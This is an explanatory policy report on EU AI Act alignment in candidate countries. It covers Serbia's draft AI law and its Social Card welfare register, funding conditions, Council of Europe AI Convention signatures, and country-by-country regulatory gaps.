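From what is publicly known, the Social Card is probably not an AI system under the AI Act. Under Article 3, an AI system must infer from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Recital 12 excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, such as a register that gathers official records and flags anyone whose recorded savings exceed a limit. The Social Card would count as an AI system if it used a model that had learned from past cases which households to flag.

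If the register did count as AI, it would almost certainly be high-risk. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. The Act exempts some systems that perform preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people. An automated assessment of someone's economic situation is profiling, so the exemption would almost certainly not cover the register, even if the government argued that it only prepares a file for a social worker.

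The classification would make a practical difference to someone like Bogdan. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in such a decision. NALED's overview lists explainability as a principle but does not mention an individual right to an explanation. The working version would at least require welfare offices to use good input data, supervise the system and respond when it threatens someone's rights. If the Social Card is not AI, none of these duties would apply.

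The Serbian parliament could avoid this result by extending the rules on benefits to all automated systems, whether or not they learn from data. Bogdan faced a disputed record and bore the burden of proof, and both problems can arise with very simple software. The 2019 strategy had recommended automation mainly for routine cases where an applicant clearly qualified, with the option of contacting an official, but the Social Card also helps to refuse people.

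The dispute over the Social Card law is before the Constitutional Court, and an AI law would not settle it. A legal opinion written for the case argues that the Social Card law unjustifiably restricts the right to social security, discriminates against Roma and breaches data protection principles.

### What the delay could cost

Serbia can receive up to €1.586 billion from the EU's Growth Plan for the Western Balkans. The AI law accounts for €13,587,623.37 of this, less than 1%. To receive that amount, Serbia had to adopt a law "based on a high-risk approach, and with the necessary enforcement structures in place" by 31 December 2025. In May 2026 the NCEU rated this step "not achieved".

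The AI law was part of a wider failure, as the monitors judged that Serbia had achieved only one of the seven digital steps they assessed. The executive summary of NCEU's *First Monitoring Report on the Implementation of the Reform Agenda* (2026) describes a pattern of well-advanced draft laws missing their deadline for reaching parliament. The AI law was at an earlier stage, since the ministry had published no draft.

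Serbia can still qualify for the money during a grace period, which for this step appears to run until the end of 2026. Passing the law may not be enough, because the condition also requires enforcement structures, and the working version gives the Agency a year to set up its register and have the first assessment bodies approved. The Commission would have to accept an agency that is not yet fully working, or the government would have to establish it in advance. The government could do this as it did for the one digital step that the monitors considered achieved, when it created a 20-person information security department days before the deadline, partly by reassigning existing staff.

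The low fines might not prevent payment. The monitors found Serbia's information security law insufficient partly because its sanctions did not match the EU's, but the condition for that law required full alignment. The condition for the AI law requires only a high-risk approach and working enforcement. Serbia could therefore be paid for a law that it would still have to change before accession.

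Serbia faces a larger obstacle outside AI policy. The monitors concluded that it no longer met the basic condition on democracy and the rule of law for receiving any Growth Plan money. If the Commission agreed, passing an AI law would not release any of the funds. In June 2026 a Commission spokesperson did not confirm reports of a possible suspension of funds, and said the Commission checks the conditions before each payment, according to BTA's *European Commission Backs Serbia's EU Path, Urges Alignment with Venice Commission Recommendations*.

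The Commission's yearly assessments have put less pressure on Serbia than EU funding has. In 2025 it rated the country "moderately prepared" in digital transformation and media, with some progress, the Serbian news site EUpravo zato reported. The progress was in media laws and 5G security. The Commission found that Serbia had only partly followed its 2024 recommendations, and told it to align further with several EU digital laws, including the AI Act. In January 2026 the Commission approved €61.1 million for three of the seven reform steps then under review, but the AI law was not yet among them. In November it proposed accession roadmaps for four countries, not including Serbia.

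The government could speed up the law by skipping impact analysis and public consultation. In March 2026 it exempted accession-related legislation from both, and the NCEU has asked it to reverse the change. If the government used the exemption here, the text could go from a closed working group to parliament without public debate about the Agency's independence or the defence exclusion.

On 6 October, as elections approached, Vreme reported that the law was still only a working version. There has been no public sign of an official draft or a parliamentary vote since the elections. The last change of government halted work on the law for months, and this time only weeks of the grace period remain. Until parliament passes the law, Serbia remains at the second level of alignment, with ethics guidelines that firms and ministries can ignore without penalty.

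## Strategies, partial rules and treaty commitments in the other countries

The other eight governments have relied mainly on planned AI strategies, binding rules for single areas or signing the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, rather than on a law covering the whole AI Act. All of these require much less of a state than Serbia's working version of such a law would.

### What a strategy or a partial rule binds a state to do

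A strategy or white paper binds a government only politically. It can give ministries tasks and deadlines, but nobody can sue if they miss one, and the next cabinet can replace the document. Ukraine's roadmap planned an AI law for 2026 at the latest, and the government moved the date to December 2028 without breaking any rule.

The most common partial rules in this group are data protection laws, which are binding but only within the area they cover. Moldova and Albania passed new ones in 2024 and Bosnia and Herzegovina in 2025, all modelled on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR restricts decisions with serious effects that a computer makes alone. If a loan officer properly reviews the computer's score before refusing a loan, that restriction generally no longer applies. The AI Act's duties for credit-scoring software would apply either way.

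Rules for public bodies leave a different gap, because a ministry may have to test software that a private employer can use untested. Such rules can still influence the market if the state buys a lot of software, since suppliers can reuse documentation written for public tenders for their private customers.

### How the Framework Convention differs from the AI Act

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. It opened the Framework Convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, after five years of preparation in which the United States, Canada and Japan took part. The treaty covers AI used by public authorities, firms acting for them, and other private actors.

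According to the Council of Europe's summary, a state that joins the treaty must ensure that AI systems respect principles such as equality, privacy and transparency. It must also ensure that people affected by a system get enough information to challenge its decisions and can complain to an authority, and that people are told when they are dealing with a machine. The state must repeatedly assess the risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, act to reduce them, and be able to ban particular uses.

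The AI Act places many similar duties directly on firms, whereas the Convention binds states and lets them choose how to meet their obligations. The Convention has no conformity assessments, notified bodies or fixed fines. A company in Podgorica that sells recruitment software could therefore ignore the Convention until Montenegro turned it into national law, and complying with it would not help the company sell in Vienna.

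States can also choose whether to apply the Convention's principles and obligations directly to private firms, as Norway has declared it will, or to take "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine chose to do. The EU has declared that it will meet its duty regarding private firms through the AI Act. Applying the Act therefore meets most of the Convention's requirements for private firms, but a country could meet the Convention's requirements and still lack most of the Act's rules. This helps explain why EU officials told Ukraine in 2024 that the treaty was no substitute for the Act.

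The Convention does not apply to national defence, so signing it would not close the gap that critics see in Serbia's defence exclusion. States also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still comply with international law.

### Who has signed, and what a signature means

A state that has signed the treaty but not ratified it is not yet a party. Under the general law of treaties, it must not defeat the treaty's purpose while it considers ratification, but it need not pass any law and has no deadline to ratify. Even after ratification, the main check is a conference of the parties' own representatives, which reviews how states apply the treaty and makes recommendations.

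The Convention enters into force only after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. In October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) listed only one ratification, by the EU, which is not a Council of Europe member. The treaty bound no candidate country at that point.

| Country | Signed | Ratified | Declared choice on private firms |
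|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | 5 September 2024 | no | none |
| Moldova | 5 September 2024 | no | none |
| Montenegro | 5 November 2024 | no | none |
| Ukraine | 15 May 2025 | no | other appropriate measures |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 9 December 2025 | no | none |
| North Macedonia | 8 May 2026 | no | none |
| Albania | 15 June 2026 | no | none |
| Serbia | no | no | none |
| Türkiye | no | no | none |
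| Kosovo | not a Council of Europe member | no | none |

The dates when countries signed the treaty do not reliably show how far they have aligned with the AI Act. Serbia has not signed, although it has a detailed text for an AI law. Georgia signed on the first day and suspended its EU accession process twelve weeks later.

The missing ratifications may matter little in the long run for countries that join the EU. Agreements the EU concludes bind its member states under EU law, so once the Convention is in force, a new member would take on much of it through the EU. Ratifying earlier would mainly protect people in the years before accession.

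### Montenegro: a closed chapter and no AI law

Montenegro provisionally closed Chapter 10, which includes AI, in December 2024. Eleven months later, the European Commission's *Montenegro 2025 Report* (2025) had one sentence on AI under that chapter. It said that Montenegro had presented an assessment of its AI landscape and "should start working towards aligning" with the AI Act, with the necessary enforcement structures. The Commission's wording implies that alignment had barely begun.

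The history of the talks helps explain this. Montenegro opened the chapter in 2014, ten years before the EU adopted the AI Act. Ukraine started later, and a benchmark for its talks on the same chapter mentions AI. The EU can also return to a provisionally closed chapter if a candidate fails to keep up with new law. Montenegro has therefore only postponed its AI obligations, though provisional closure has removed one incentive to meet them early.

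The assessment the Commission mentioned is a study of readiness, not a legal plan. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and the Ministry of Public Administration produced it together. UNDP's *The Artificial Intelligence Landscape Assessment (AILA)* (2024) examines ethics and the government's roles as a user and an enabler of AI. According to the Western Balkans Info Hub's *Montenegro Presents its first AI Readiness Assessment Report for the Public Administration*, one of the assessment's main messages was that Montenegro must invest in skills, knowledge and infrastructure before AI can improve public services.

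Montenegro's government has since begun work on its first AI strategy, for 2026–2030. Digital Watch's *Montenegro* lists ethics, regulation and skills among the priorities, along with the use of AI in public administration, health, the economy and security. Montenegro reaches the first level of alignment because it has signed the Framework Convention. A strategy still in preparation would not be enough even for that level.

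The wider accession talks moved much faster in 2026. European Western Balkans, in *Montenegro and Albania make strong progress, while others stagnate* (2026), converted the Commission's readiness grades into numbers from 1 to 5. Montenegro's average across all chapters rose from 3.45 to 3.98, the highest in the region. On 6 November it provisionally closed two more chapters, including the one on free movement of goods (European Commission, *EU and Montenegro close accession negotiations on free movement of goods*, 2026). The AI Act builds on the EU's general system of product testing and market surveillance, which that chapter covers. Montenegro may therefore have more of the groundwork for regulating AI in products, such as medical devices, than its lack of an AI law suggests.

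A short law that names the authorities, gives them powers and sets penalties would be more useful to Montenegro than a full national copy of the Act. With accession this close, the country would have to repeal most of a full copy within a few years.

Montenegro may find it harder to find people to run the authorities than to write the law. In the same 2025 report, the Commission urged it to speed up the creation of its cybersecurity agency and noted several failed attempts to fill empty seats on the media regulator's council. An AI authority would need technical staff and politically acceptable board members, as those bodies do. If Montenegro waits until the accession treaty is signed to set one up, the Act could become binding there before anyone is ready to enforce it.

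### Moldova: can the chapter close without a law?

Moldova signed the Framework Convention on the same day as Georgia but has continued its accession talks. It has completed screening for Chapter 10, according to IPN's *Moldova completes screening on Chapter 10 in EU accession negotiations*. However, screening sets no deadline for passing the missing laws.

The Moldovan government's main AI document has focused on growth. In July 2025, Prime Minister Dorin Recean said the authorities were preparing a national vision for AI development by 2030, with a clear agenda for investment, the state news agency Moldpres (2025) reported. Such a vision could also help prepare for regulation, but only a law could impose duties on the firms that receive the investment.

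Moldova has also set up at least one body for AI policy, a Sub-Council on Artificial Intelligence and Data Governance mentioned by CSO Meter (2026), which monitors conditions for civil society. A council can help ministries agree on a policy, but it does not replace the market surveillance authority that the AI Act requires.

Moldova could soon need rules for AI in social benefits. Its labour ministry and the institutions under it ran 14 separate information systems, and officials mistakenly excluded some people from benefits because the systems were poorly linked. In January 2025 the government approved the concept for a new system, eSocial, to digitise benefits and social services. Better links between the databases could prevent such errors without AI. But if officials later added a model that learned from past cases, Moldova would face the same questions as Serbia does with its Social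 Card, and would need rules on testing and human oversight that its data protection law does not fully provide.

Moldova's digital ministry expects to close Chapter 10 provisionally by the end of 2026, with AI among the main topics of the talks, as Kalak reported in *Moldova Aims to Close EU Digitalization Chapter by End of 2026*. The date is ambitious, and Moldova will probably miss it if the EU insists on a law and an authority. The talks will therefore test how seriously the EU takes AI as a condition. Moldovan officials attended the April 2024 meeting at which the EU urged Ukraine to legislate early. If the EU nevertheless closes Moldova's chapter on the basis of plans, Ukraine could reasonably ask for the same treatment, and its own deadline of December 2028 would look less like an obstacle.

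The accession roadmap that the Commission proposed for Moldova in November 2026 gives both sides a reason to settle the question soon. Moldova is much smaller than Ukraine and has fewer specialists to draft a law and staff a regulator, so it would gain more than Ukraine from sharing a regulatory sandbox with a neighbour. Romania would be an obvious partner because the two countries share a language.

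### Georgia: alignment without accession

A year after Georgia's government suspended the accession process, the Commission called Georgia a candidate country in name only. Georgia still has to align with the acquis to join, but the EU is not negotiating dates with it.

Georgian firms that sell AI systems in the EU must still follow the Act, like the firm in Chișinău described earlier. People affected by AI systems inside Georgia lose most from the stalled talks, because they depend on Georgian law.

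Suppose, for example, that police used facial recognition to search recorded camera footage for people at a demonstration in Tbilisi. Under the AI Act, this would be a high-risk use. Police generally need approval from a court or another authority whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review, and they may not run untargeted searches unconnected to a crime. The Act also bans live identification in public places for law enforcement, with narrow exceptions. Georgia has no accession deadline for adopting any of these limits.

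The Framework Convention could fill part of this gap because it is a Council of Europe treaty and does not depend on EU accession. If Georgia ratified it and it entered into force, people identified in this way would be entitled to information and an effective way to complain. But the treaty does not require governments to apply its provisions to activities that protect national security, and Georgia could argue that policing a demonstration is one of them. Review by other governments under the Convention would also put less pressure on Georgia than the prospect of EU membership once did.

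A government outside the accession process can also adopt only the parts of the Act it likes. It could set up a regulatory sandbox to attract start-ups and leave out the limits on police use of AI, and the EU would have no negotiating chapter to delay in response. Even a complete copy of the Act would protect people only if courts and regulators were willing to refuse police requests. Formal alignment is therefore weaker evidence of future protection in Georgia than in Montenegro, where the EU will eventually have to decide whether the institutions work.

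### Albania: the AI "minister"

Albania has gone further than its neighbours in giving AI a public role. In January 2025 the government added a virtual assistant called Diella to e-Albania, its public services portal. In September Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a "minister" for public procurement and promised that tenders would be free of corruption. A presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister.

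Albania had approved a methodology and technical standards for AI in public bodies in 2024, but it had no general AI law when Diella received the title. Full alignment with the AI Act would change fairly little for Diella. As a chatbot, it would mainly have to make clear that users are dealing with a machine. Annex III does not list choosing the winners of public tenders, so a system that did this would probably not be high-risk.

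A company that lost a tender because of a faulty algorithm would have to rely on procurement law, which in the EU entitles bidders to reasons and a review. The Framework Convention could add to this protection, because it covers public authorities' use of AI that affects the rule of law, whether or not that use is on a list. Albania signed it nine months after Diella's appointment. Ratifying the convention and publishing how much of each tender decision the software makes would do more to control Diella than copying the Act's high-risk chapter.

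Albania still needs that chapter for hiring, credit and welfare systems. In the Commission's 2026 assessment, its readiness improved in 20 of 33 accession chapters, and its average score rose from 2.8 to 3.31, according to European Western Balkans' calculations. The government also hopes to join the EU soon, so it faces the same choice as Montenegro between a full AI law that would apply only briefly and a short one that sets up an authority.

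### North Macedonia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Kosovo and Türkiye

North Macedonia signed the Framework Convention when Alain Berset, the Council of Europe's secretary general, visited Skopje. The country's average readiness is 3.13, the same as Serbia's, and neither country's score has changed much in three years. A national AI law would be useful for longer in North Macedonia than in Montenegro, because North Macedonia will probably join the EU later. The government has time to copy the Act in stages, starting with the bans.

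Bosnia and Herzegovina has the region's lowest average, 1.67, which did not change in 2026. An AI law there also raises a constitutional problem, since the state shares power with two largely self-governing entities. Parliament would have to decide whether a single state authority could inspect a hospital or police force that an entity runs. The country's data protection agency already works at state level, so it would be a natural place to begin.

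Kosovo's average also did not change, remaining at 2.11. Kosovo could not sign the Framework Convention with the others because it does not belong to the Council of Europe, and it could join later only by invitation. It can still copy the AI Act into national law on its own, which is the more practical route.

At the end of 2025, Türkiye had AI bills but no general AI law. A bill that reached parliament in June 2024 copied the numbers from the AI Act's highest fine, €35 million or 7% of turnover, but set the fixed amount in lira. That made it 35 million lira, then worth about €1 million. A fine of 7% of turnover could still hurt a large company, but the bill was very short and left out most of the duties that the EU's fines enforce.

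Türkiye's membership talks have stalled, but it has a commercial reason to align with the AI Act that the other countries lack. Its customs union with the EU already requires it to follow EU law on many industrial products, and the EU recognises Turkish notified bodies for some of them. If both sides extended that arrangement to the AI Act, a Turkish assessor could certify a medical device containing AI for sale in the EU. Turkish manufacturers could benefit without any progress towards membership, but they would need the extension in place by August 2028, when the high-risk rules for such products begin to apply.
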